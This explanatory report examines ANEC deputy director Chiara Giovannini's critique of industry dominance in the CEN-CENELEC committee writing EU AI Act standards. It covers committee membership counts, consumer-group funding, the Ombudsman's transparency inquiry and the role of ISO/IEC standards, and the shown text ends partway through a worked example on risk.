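# Chiara Giovannini's critique of industry dominance in AI standard-setting

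## What Giovannini argues, and how a technical standard gains legal force in the EU

Chiara Giovannini is Deputy Director General of ANEC, the Brussels association that represents European consumers in the making of technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, test or manage something, such as a lighter that small children cannot work or a phone's charging port. Since 2021 ANEC has objected to the European Union's reliance on standards to carry out its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that grades AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones. It argues that private organisations write the standards and large companies dominate the process. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law, even where they settle questions about people's rights. Consumer groups can comment, but in ANEC's view they lack the money and votes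 to prevail.

Giovannini has worked at ANEC since 2002. According to her speaker profile on the events site Sched, she joined as a programme manager after working at the Swiss Consumers Organisation, and now leads ANEC's work on accessibility and the digital society. She sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside members. The forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. She is also a "sherpa" in the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which means she does the preparatory work for a principal.

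So the criticism comes from inside the system. ANEC gets its funding mainly from the EU and EFTA (the trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and it wants better standards rather than fewer. In a June 2023 talk, *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations*, Giovannini (2023) counted child-resistant lighters, the common phone charger and safe sound limits for music players among ANEC's successes.

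As of December 2026, the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring are due to apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards they were due to produce, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

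### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

Since 1985, legislators have set "essential requirements" in EU product law and left the technical detail to standards. A European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law is called a harmonised standard. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the Commission requests and assesses these standards, and how far the standards bodies must open the work to outsiders.

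Article 17 of the AI Act illustrates how a technical standard gains legal force, because its standard is the furthest along in the process. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. It leaves much of the detail to the provider, who will want to know what is enough to comply.

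The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, its formal order for standards. The AI request is dated 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations that had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request that covers Article 17 along with the articles on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines in both requests.

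Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text, and the full committee takes the key decisions. The convenor of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the quality management standard, comes from Small Business Standards, an association for small firms. This is some evidence against critics' description of the committee as a club of large companies. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

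A finished draft then goes to public enquiry, where any interested party may comment through the national standards bodies. These bodies hold a Formal Vote, and if the text passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

It still has no special legal standing at that point. The Commission must first assess whether the standard meets the requirements of the Act and of the request. For AI, it has chosen to use its own staff for this instead of the outside consultants it often uses. They work from a checklist the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU legislation, avoid interpreting legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Parliament's timeline shows the publication of the quality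 management standard in October 2026 but not its citation, which is a separate step.

Once a standard is cited, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a provider may ignore the standard, but must then prove by other means that its product complies, which costs more and takes longer. Providers of certain high-risk systems who apply harmonised standards can also rely on internal checks instead of an outside assessor.

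Public authorities keep some control after a standard is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, known as common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to do so for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

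### Who may vote

Only the members of CEN and CENELEC can vote in JTC 21, not companies or ANEC. These members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries: the 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey. Each runs a "mirror committee" on AI, where interested people from that country discuss the European drafts and form a national position. Under the principle of national delegation, the national body then sends delegates and casts the vote. The guide for civil society groups in ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* therefore advises them to join their national mirror committee if they want a say in the final decision.

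This formally treats a large software company and a consumer group alike, but the outcome depends on who takes part at national level. Membership of national standards bodies costs money, and CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, observed that these bodies consist mostly of companies.

Regulation 1025/2012 is meant to correct for this. Its Annex III lists categories of under-represented interests for which the Commission may fund a European association. The four associations with this status are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC (the trade union confederation) for workers and Small Business Standards for small firms. They are called "Annex III organisations" after this regulation's annex, not Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI.

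ANEC can place a representative on any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group, read the working documents and comment on drafts. Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also had the right to submit a formal "Opinion" on a draft at the enquiry or Formal Vote stage. Giovannini told her 2023 audience that the Opinion is "not a vote", though ANEC finds it valuable.

The case for not giving ANEC a vote depends on consumer groups sitting on the national mirror committees. If they do, and each national vote reflects a consensus that includes that country's consumers, a separate vote for ANEC would count those consumers twice. The Commission acknowledged to the Ombudsman that the Annex III organisations see uneven national participation as weakening their influence in Europe.

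### Two judgments that changed the stakes

All of this matters more because harmonised standards have legal force. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a dispute between a builder and its supplier of crushed stone, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of the legal effects it produces. The Ombudsman also reads the judgment as requiring the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring", and the Commission accepts that duty.

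In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which the standards bodies sell and protect by copyright. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards were part of EU law and the rule of law requires free access to the law.

Together, the two rulings make the authorship of standards a political question. People who write part of the law exercise some public power, so it is fair to ask who chose them and whom they work for and answer to. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that monitors corporate lobbying, criticises JTC 21 on these grounds. The group then complained to the Ombudsman, asking among other things that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.

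The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect and so is not yet part of EU law. It reads the 2024 judgment as not covering drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and it argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is at least arguable as an answer about access to documents, because the Court did tie disclosure to legal effect, but it does much less to answer the worry about who writes the standards. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the law's requirements. It can cite a text or refuse it, but the experts write it, and they have made their choices by the time it becomes law. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, has since supported more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency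 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, announced her request to the Commission.

### The argument against delegation

EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes* states the case more fully than any other text Giovannini had a part in. ANEC wrote this short paper with EDRi (a network of digital rights groups) and the European Disability Forum (EDF), and it lists Giovannini as the ANEC contact. The paper is undated but most likely dates from 2022, since it calls the Commission's Standardisation Strategy of February 2022 "new" and treats the AI Act as a draft.

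The argument starts from the claim that AI standards settle questions of rights as well as engineering. Bias is the usual example. If software for sorting job applications rejects more women than men, its maker could aim for equal shares of men and women among those who pass, equal chances among equally qualified applicants, or equal rates of error. An engineer can calculate all three, but these aims can conflict, and choosing between them means deciding what equal treatment is. ANEC complained in its guide that the proposed Act left "unwanted bias" undefined, so standards bodies would have to define it. The joint paper criticizes the draft's provision on bias in data, Article 10(2)(f), for the same reason.

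Gornet and Maxwell independently support this premise. They argue that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because a violation depends too much on context and a judge has to establish it. They still think standards can help spread good practice. The European Commission (2025), answering questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, conceded that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It replied that rights organisations, including ANEC, are taking part in the work, and that its request refers to inclusiveness and expertise in fundamental rights.

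Under the Commission's own checklist, a standard should not interpret the law, yet it should also leave no room for arbitrary choices. Both seem possible for a procedure such as record-keeping, but it is hard to see how a standard on bias could be precise enough to test against without interpreting what the law means by discrimination. Standards bodies may avoid the problem. In a doctoral thesis, Gornet finds that they keep their documents general so that they don't have to make hard normative choices. That would weaken the charge that engineers are legislating, but it would hardly reassure ANEC, because each provider would then choose its own measure of fairness and, if the Commission accepted so loose a standard, would still enjoy the presumption of conformity.

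ANEC, EDRi and EDF describe the European standards organisations as dominated by industry and closed to anyone without the resources to learn the procedures and pay to take part. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which companies and consultancies made up 55% of JTC 21's members, though the Commission disputes this picture. In 2023, Giovannini compared 65 ANEC experts with more than 125,000 from business, across all fields of standardisation, not only AI.

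The three organisations conclude from this that private bodies are making choices that belong to elected legislators. They say ANEC calls this "regulation by private bodies", but their footnote cites a 2021 paper by BEUC, the main European consumer organisation. They propose limiting standards to technical performance, documentation and process, and writing the Act in enough detail that nobody has to interpret rights later. BEUC and ANEC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) repeats the aim more generally, calling for a system without any delegation of lawmaking.

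Giovannini's remarks in her own name are milder. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC participates in EP IMCO's exchange of views on European standardization policy*, she told a European Parliament committee on 5 September 2024 that European values and fundamental rights must be central to the standards for laws such as the AI Act. The following month, she said in a statement in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC celebrates World Standards Day 2024* that standards "should not overlook the societal implications of AI risks on consumers". She does not raise the issue of companies from outside Europe in these statements or in her 2023 talk. That criticism comes from ANEC and its allies. ANEC's factsheet *AI Trustworthiness* warns of the strong influence of "non-democratic countries and powerful global industry voices", and the joint paper refers to multinational corporations whose interests "do not fully align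 with EU values". Even they object to global companies and their interests rather than to nationality as such.

The Commission defends industry's role mainly on practical grounds. Turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and companies will have to apply the result. That is a good reason to involve company engineers, but it does not show that they should decide what counts as discrimination. The joint paper leaves them the technical work in any case.

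A stronger objection is that standards are voluntary, so nobody has delegated any lawmaking. ANEC (2025) itself relied on this point when the Commission was considering a delay to the high-risk rules, replying that standards are "not a precondition for legal obligations" and that companies could act on the Act's principles without them. This seems to conflict with the charge of private regulation, but the two are compatible because a company may be free to ignore a standard and still have a strong incentive to follow it. The legislators' conduct suggests that this incentive matters more than the freedom to ignore standards. In May 2026 Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that delayed the high-risk rules, and cited the late standards as one of the reasons.

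## Who writes the AI standards, and what consumer groups can afford

ANEC's complaint about private regulation would be weaker if the people writing the standards fairly represented the people they affect. Outsiders cannot easily check this because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that even on the committee's internal platform, an expert's entry gives only the national standards body that appointed them. The entries would therefore not distinguish a Microsoft engineer from a trade unionist appointed by the same body.

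### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn to get around the secrecy. For its January 2025 report, it searched the site for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 fell into none of these groups.

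The American share is smaller than some coverage suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives came from US corporations, which is about 13 or 14 people, fewer than a tenth of everyone it found. That fits the employees it lists: four from Microsoft, four from IBM, two from Amazon, at least one from Google, and others from Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet's Euronews article, put the figure right after the total for companies and consultancies, so a reader could easily take it as a quarter of a larger group. More than half of the company representatives were European, and the only Chinese company was Huawei, with four people. Judged by headcount, the complaint about non-European companies is therefore much weaker than the complaint about companies in general.

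Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged gaps in its sample. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57. The share of companies and consultancies would then be between 39%, if all 57 came from outside industry, and about 68%, if they all came from industry. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a seat on the committee, which could bias the sample, although the group saw no reason to expect a bias among people who mention their membership online.

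The Commission cited a different result in its 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered or how large each group was, and the results can only be viewed with a login. It also said in the reply that it held no official statistics on the subject. A year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

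How consultants are classified could alone account for the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory reasonably counted them with the companies, because they need not publicly declare whose interests they are paid to represent. But a consultant who works alone may well tick "independent" on a form. If the 29 people outside the main groups all belong on the questionnaire's non-industry side, that side has 65 of the 143 people before any consultants are added. It would pass one half if only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, and would reach 62% if all 24 did.

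Uneven response rates can also hide an industry majority. In a hypothetical committee with 110 people from industry and 90 from elsewhere, industry has a 55% majority. If 40% of the industry members and 60% of the others return the form, there are 44 answers from industry and 54 from everyone else, so the others appear to have a 55% majority. A skew in that direction is plausible, since people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

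Industry is the largest single interest on Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, but it is uncertain whether it has a majority. ANEC goes further in its guide for civil society, saying that industry sends "the vast majority" of the experts drafting AI standards. Neither count supports that, though parts of the guide date from before the Act's adoption, when the balance may have been worse. The Commission's figure offers consumers limited reassurance, because its majority includes public authorities and academics. They may bring useful knowledge, but they do not represent consumers, and the majority could still contain very few people who do.

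### Seats, votes and hours

The evidence of an industry majority is stronger for the national committees, where countries decide how to vote, because some national bodies publish their members and researchers don't have to rely on LinkedIn. According to Kroet, 56% of the experts on the French AI committee represent corporate interests, as do 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 4% of the French committee came from civil society, as did two of the 89 people on the British one. These three committees may not be typical of all 34 countries. Still, a multinational with offices in several countries can join several committees, which few consumer groups could do. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their home committee has agreed, but they have some influence over that position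 and how firmly they defend it.

A headcount also shows little about who writes the text. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves or their employers, not their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can offer it as a first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Another expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

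Most of these accounts come from critics, some of them anonymous, who may remember the worst meetings most clearly. Neither count covers whose comments JTC 21 accepts, which would be more informative. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) lists proposing performance indicators for the working groups among the inclusiveness group's tasks. An obvious indicator to add would be the share of accepted comments by type of organisation.

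ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see the texts afterwards for final comments. The board also allowed publication without a Formal Vote if the vote at public enquiry is positive. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. Both measures are reasonable responses to delay, but the first favours people who already have the most time to give, and the second removes one of the two stages at which ANEC can submit a formal Opinion.

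### What the money buys

The EU already funds consumer representation in standard-setting. According to the European Commission, it gives average yearly operating grants, which help run an organisation, of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million in action grants, which pay for specific projects. These grants cover all fields of standardisation, not only AI. The Commission says funding for the four organisations grew in line with their workload from 2015 to 2023 and covers most of their costs of taking part.

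In a July 2025 reply to a Commission consultation, ANEC (2025) accepted that the organisations' overall budgets had risen, but said its own EU funding that year was still about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, while its work had grown. Giovannini is one of the two contacts named in the reply.

Both statements can be true. The Commission starts from 2015 and ANEC from 2007, so a fall between those years would appear only in ANEC's comparison. The Commission's statement also covers four organisations together, while ANEC's covers only itself. ANEC adjusts for inflation, and the Commission does not say whether it does. A grant that rises by 20% while prices rise by 40% buys about 14% less. If ANEC's 2025 grant was close to its average of €1.37 million, a shortfall of €400,000 means the grant has lost a little under a quarter of its 2007 purchasing power. Since 2017 ANEC has raised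 €1.4 million from other sources, or roughly €165,000 a year, which covers less than half of the shortfall.

The comparison with 2007 matters less for ANEC's influence on the AI standards than the time and money needed to follow the committee today. JTC 21 has five working groups. In November 2025, one was going through the risk management standard clause by clause, while others worked on data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback and participating actively in meetings is "a full-time job". Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. The workload is a strain for everyone involved, and in March 2025 JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper with tips on managing stress, according to ETUC's April 2025 newsletter.

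No one has published a full cost, but it can be roughly estimated. If an expert needs two days a week to read drafts, write comments and attend meetings for one working group, five groups would take ten days a week, or two full-time people. At €100,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost €200,000, about 15% of ANEC's average EU grant, for a single committee. ANEC also has to cover child safety, the green transition and other fields. It says that even with outside money it finds it difficult, "if not impossible", to engage in JTC 21 as effectively as multinationals do. That seems right, since a large technology company can treat the same sum as an ordinary cost of entering a regulated market.

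### Why the Commission wants company engineers in the room

The delays have strengthened the European Commission's practical argument for involving industry, which is that companies have the expertise and will have to use the standards. Commission officials told a meeting in late 2025 that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical experts, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. Excluding company engineers would make that shortage worse, and standards can't protect people if companies are unable to apply them.

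Two further points count in industry's favour. First, companies do not form a single bloc. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reports that most of the European firms it found had just one person on the committee, and that they came from fields as different as telecoms and medical devices, so a maker of scanners may have little in common with Google. Second, civil society is better represented than usual. The Commission names 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active participants alongside the Annex III organisations, and says that ANEC has experts in every working group. Some civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, agreed that participation had grown but wanted to see the votes before judging its effect.

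Industry's expertise justifies its presence in standard-setting, but not any particular share of the seats. The Commission's review of finished standards is a limited safeguard because several different texts might satisfy the law, some cheaper for companies and some safer for consumers. If JTC 21 sends the cheapest acceptable text, the Commission has no obvious ground for refusing it. Consumer experts therefore have to win the argument during drafting, which depends on their having the time and money to take part.

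ANEC has tried to bring more consumer experts into standard-setting. In 2025 it used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine, from Austria, Germany, Cyprus, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Italy. They met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April, where they received training and spoke with officials from the Commission's AI Office and the management of CEN and CENELEC. ANEC wants them to work at national level as well as in JTC 21, which is sensible because the national bodies hold the votes. But the numbers remain small, and one more consumer expert on the Dutch committee would only lower industry's share there from 58% to 57%. ANEC has also written a checklist for testing draft standards against fundamental rights, so that groups without specialists can send useful comments during a public enquiry.

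ANEC also helps lead the inclusiveness group, which ETUC and Small Business Standards started in January 2023. ETUC's Philippe Saint-Aubin chairs it, and ANEC's Cezara Popovici joined him as co-chair in spring 2025. The group meets monthly, produces a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and has posted proposals for widening participation on the same closed platform as the questionnaire results. The group gives ANEC a say in how the committee treats outsiders, but the requirements come from the working groups.

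On 17 November 2025, Giovannini spoke about the practical obstacles to participation before an audience of CEN and CENELEC members and EU officials. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC joins CEN and CENELEC dialogue on standardization*, she asked for waived participation fees, free access to drafts and better training. She also said that EU and EFTA support for umbrella groups such as ANEC remains essential, and that these groups complement national delegation. In this summary, which the standards bodies published themselves, she does not accuse industry of dominating the system. Waived fees, free drafts and better training would make it cheaper for consumer groups to join, but continued public funding matters more for the months of work that follow, which require paid staff.

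### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates failures by EU institutions to act lawfully or follow good administrative practice, on 16 July 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was against the Commission for not making them more open and balanced. Besides asking for affiliations and minutes to be published, the group wanted consultants to name the clients they represent. It modelled its demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

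European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She asked the Commission 13 questions, including how many JTC 21 members represented each type of interest, and asked to inspect a list of members' names and affiliations.

The European Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission pointed out that such a rule would shut AI companies out of JTC 21. This is a good objection to that part of the proposal, but not to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would hurt sales. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish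 who sits on their AI committees.

The experts' code of conduct is a smaller obstacle than Corporate Europe Observatory suggested. The group quoted it as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. In the fuller wording that the Commission supplied, this rule applies when someone uses information from a meeting that the official minutes do not include, and it does not apply if consent is given. The rule limits what experts may say about one another, but it does not obviously prevent the organisations from publishing a list of experts.

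Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it does to support inclusiveness. She still wanted to know whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or participant lists. Her staff asked to meet Commission staff before 16 June.

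The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her press notice led with the request for more transparency.

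Anjinho's independent finding that the Commission did its job undercuts the claim that nobody supervises the process. But she was judging the Commission's conduct, and the summary contains no finding on whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding, and the Commission cannot simply rewrite the rules of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. However, its standardisation request already obliges them to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation and effective participation. The Commission could ask them to include the number of experts by type of employer, with consultants counted separately, and publish the figures.

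## How much weight international AI standards should carry in Europe

JTC 21 can write European AI standards itself or adopt texts from SC 42, the AI standards committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ANEC objects that consumer groups have even less say there than in Europe. Supporters of international standards answer that companies should not have to follow different standards in every market.

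### How an SC 42 text becomes European

Like JTC 21, SC 42 consists of national standards bodies, but they come from all over the world. *European standardization in flux*, a study by the Amsterdam political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, reports that it had 51 participating members and 26 observers in November 2025. Its members include the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as European countries. SC 42 had 82 standards published or in progress, about twice as many as JTC 21, and about 20 of them overlapped with JTC 21's programme.

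CEN has the Vienna Agreement with ISO, and CENELEC has the Frankfurt Agreement with IEC. These agreements let the European and international bodies develop a text together, with one side in the lead, and approve it at the same time. If ISO and IEC lead, their joint committee SC 42 drafts the text, and the European national bodies vote on whether to adopt it, unchanged or with European amendments. Otherwise JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts its own standard, which may still borrow from international ones. A standard's number usually shows where it was drafted. EN ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, came from SC 42, while EN 18286, on quality management, came from JTC 21.

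CEN and CENELEC choose the route, and BEUC and ANEC complained in their 2024 paper that the Commission has no say in it. But an adopted standard has no legal force until the Commission assesses and cites it. Since 2023, only national bodies from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have been allowed to decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested.

In some fields Europe relies heavily on international standards. According to BEUC and ANEC's figures from 2023, 721 of CENELEC's harmonised standards (55%) were identical to IEC publications, another 194 (15%) were based on them, and 399 had no connection with IEC. ISO had drafted a little more than a quarter of CEN's harmonised standards.

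JTC 21 began in much the same way. It had published 11 documents by its plenary meeting in May 2025, and eight of them carry ISO/IEC numbers, according to the list in ETUC's June 2025 newsletter. The other three are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. National bodies had also approved four international standards on data quality, which would bring the total to 12 ISO/IEC documents out of 15.

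Most of these texts supply vocabulary, overviews and guidance. Europe has imported most of its AI vocabulary from SC 42, but it is itself writing most of the standards meant to give effect to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft of the quality management standard, lists the others in an annex. The five main ones, which cover risk management, data, cybersecurity and the two parts of a "trustworthiness framework", all have European numbers. Two of the four supporting standards, on keeping logs and on testing language software, are international.

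### Why ANEC distrusts the international route

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires the European standards organisations to encourage and facilitate the effective participation of consumers and other under-represented groups. The regulation defines those organisations separately from ISO and IEC, so the duty applies only at the European level. BEUC and ANEC say that ISO and IEC have no equivalent rule.

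ANEC has the right to join any CEN or CENELEC committee, but at ISO or IEC an outside organisation must apply to each committee for "liaison" status, and the committee's national members decide. Some committees have refused ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards, according to a 2025 report by the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation that Hennessy and Mügge quote. The forum did not list ANEC among them, but ANEC complained in its July 2025 reply to the European Commission that it cannot afford to take part in ISO and IEC work systematically. The Commission acknowledged to the Ombudsman that the Annex III organisations still have difficulty contributing to international standards.

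ANEC then argues that others fill the space. Its 2025 factsheet, *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, connects the push for single global technology standards with the influence of large companies and undemocratic governments. SC 42's membership confirms that such governments have seats, but not that they have shaped any particular text. Hennessy and Mügge cite work on China's growing presence in ISO and IEC, but also studies that found more European and North American influence on digital standards.

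The last part of the objection concerns timing. Suppose SC 42 settles how to measure the accuracy of language software, and JTC 21 then proposes to adopt the text unchanged. A consumer expert who first sees it then can ask the national bodies to reject or amend it, but every amendment makes the European version differ from the global one, which defeats the purpose of adopting it. BEUC and ANEC add that the Annex III organisations often cannot read the international text beforehand, so they cannot comment on whether it fits European law.

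This is a disadvantage, but European countries have more power in SC 42 than the argument implies. ISO's rules reject a draft if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, so if all 51 members voted, 13 countries could block it together. But European countries seldom act together. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission itself has found that member states, standards bodies and European industry do not coordinate well in international work. A consumer group on a national AI committee can influence its country's vote at both levels, which gives ANEC another reason to train people to join those committees.

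ANEC accepts a role for international standards in Europe. ANEC and BEUC's *Roadmap and call for evidence on the evaluation of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (2023) asked the Commission to examine whether its standardisation requests should set conditions on handing work to ISO and IEC. Their 2024 paper proposed that the Commission could reserve the drafting of a given standard for Europe. Where it allowed ISO or IEC to lead, the Annex III organisations would automatically take part and could read the texts. Europe could still adopt existing international standards after reviewing and, if necessary, revising them. ANEC's 2025 reply, which names Giovannini as a contact, repeated that the Commission must be able to keep work in Europe to protect European values.

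EU law cannot require ISO to admit a consumer group, but it could forbid CEN from handing a project over to ISO unless ISO admitted one. That would work only as long as ISO wanted the project.

### The case for one global standard

International trade law favours global standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as the basis for their technical regulations. Without such a rule, a country could keep out foreign products by writing specifications that only its own companies meet. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements also give priority to international standards.

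Organisations outside Europe have an interest in how much weight the EU gives international standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) announced a coordinated response to the European Commission's consultation on Regulation 1025/2012, building on its response on behalf of its members to the Commission's September 2023 call for evidence.

The economic argument for international standards is that they spare companies from duplicating compliance work. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that the Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If two other markets required similar work under different rules, complying in all three would cost about €72,000 to €121,000 for one product. A company with millions of customers would hardly notice, but a small one might stay out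 of two of the markets. Common standards can therefore help small firms compete with large ones, and consumers may gain from wider choice and lower prices.

Common standards also save experts' time, which JTC 21 badly needs, because they write each text once instead of twice. Some experts already sit on both committees. Working on international standards also lets Europe spread its own ideas. Hennessy and Mügge note that the term "trustworthy AI", which an EU expert group promoted in 2019, has since entered ISO and IEC's work. If Europeans put all their effort into JTC 21, people with other priorities would write the standards that the rest of the world uses.

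These arguments are good where countries want the same thing. A common format for an AI system's logs, for example, has few disadvantages for European consumers and may make faults easier to trace. The arguments are weaker where a standard has to implement a law that other countries do not have. Under the trade agreement, governments need not follow an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health or safety. CEN and CENELEC are partners in the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, but they also have goals besides global uniformity. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), they welcomed the quality management standard partly because it supports "a more common European approach to trustworthy AI".

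### Two meanings of risk

An international alternative to that standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, already existed. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. ISO/IEC 42001 looks very close to what Article 17 of the AI Act requires, and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a good deal of work.

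The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for Article 17. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the aim of the management system. It did not elaborate, but the definitions make the difference fairly clear. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which in practice means uncertainty about whether the organisation will achieve its objectives. The European draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes injury to health and interference with fundamental rights.

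An AI fall detector, which the European draft mentions as an example product, shows why this matters. The device monitors an older person's movements and calls for help if they fall. Suppose a maker's 10,000 customers have 2,000 falls a year, and the device misses 5% of them, or 100. Each missed fall costs the maker an average of €500 in refunds and claims, for a total of €50,000. A better sensor would halve the misses, saving the maker €25,000 a year, but it would cost €200,000 a year. If the maker considers only its own objectives, it may reasonably decide to accept the risk.

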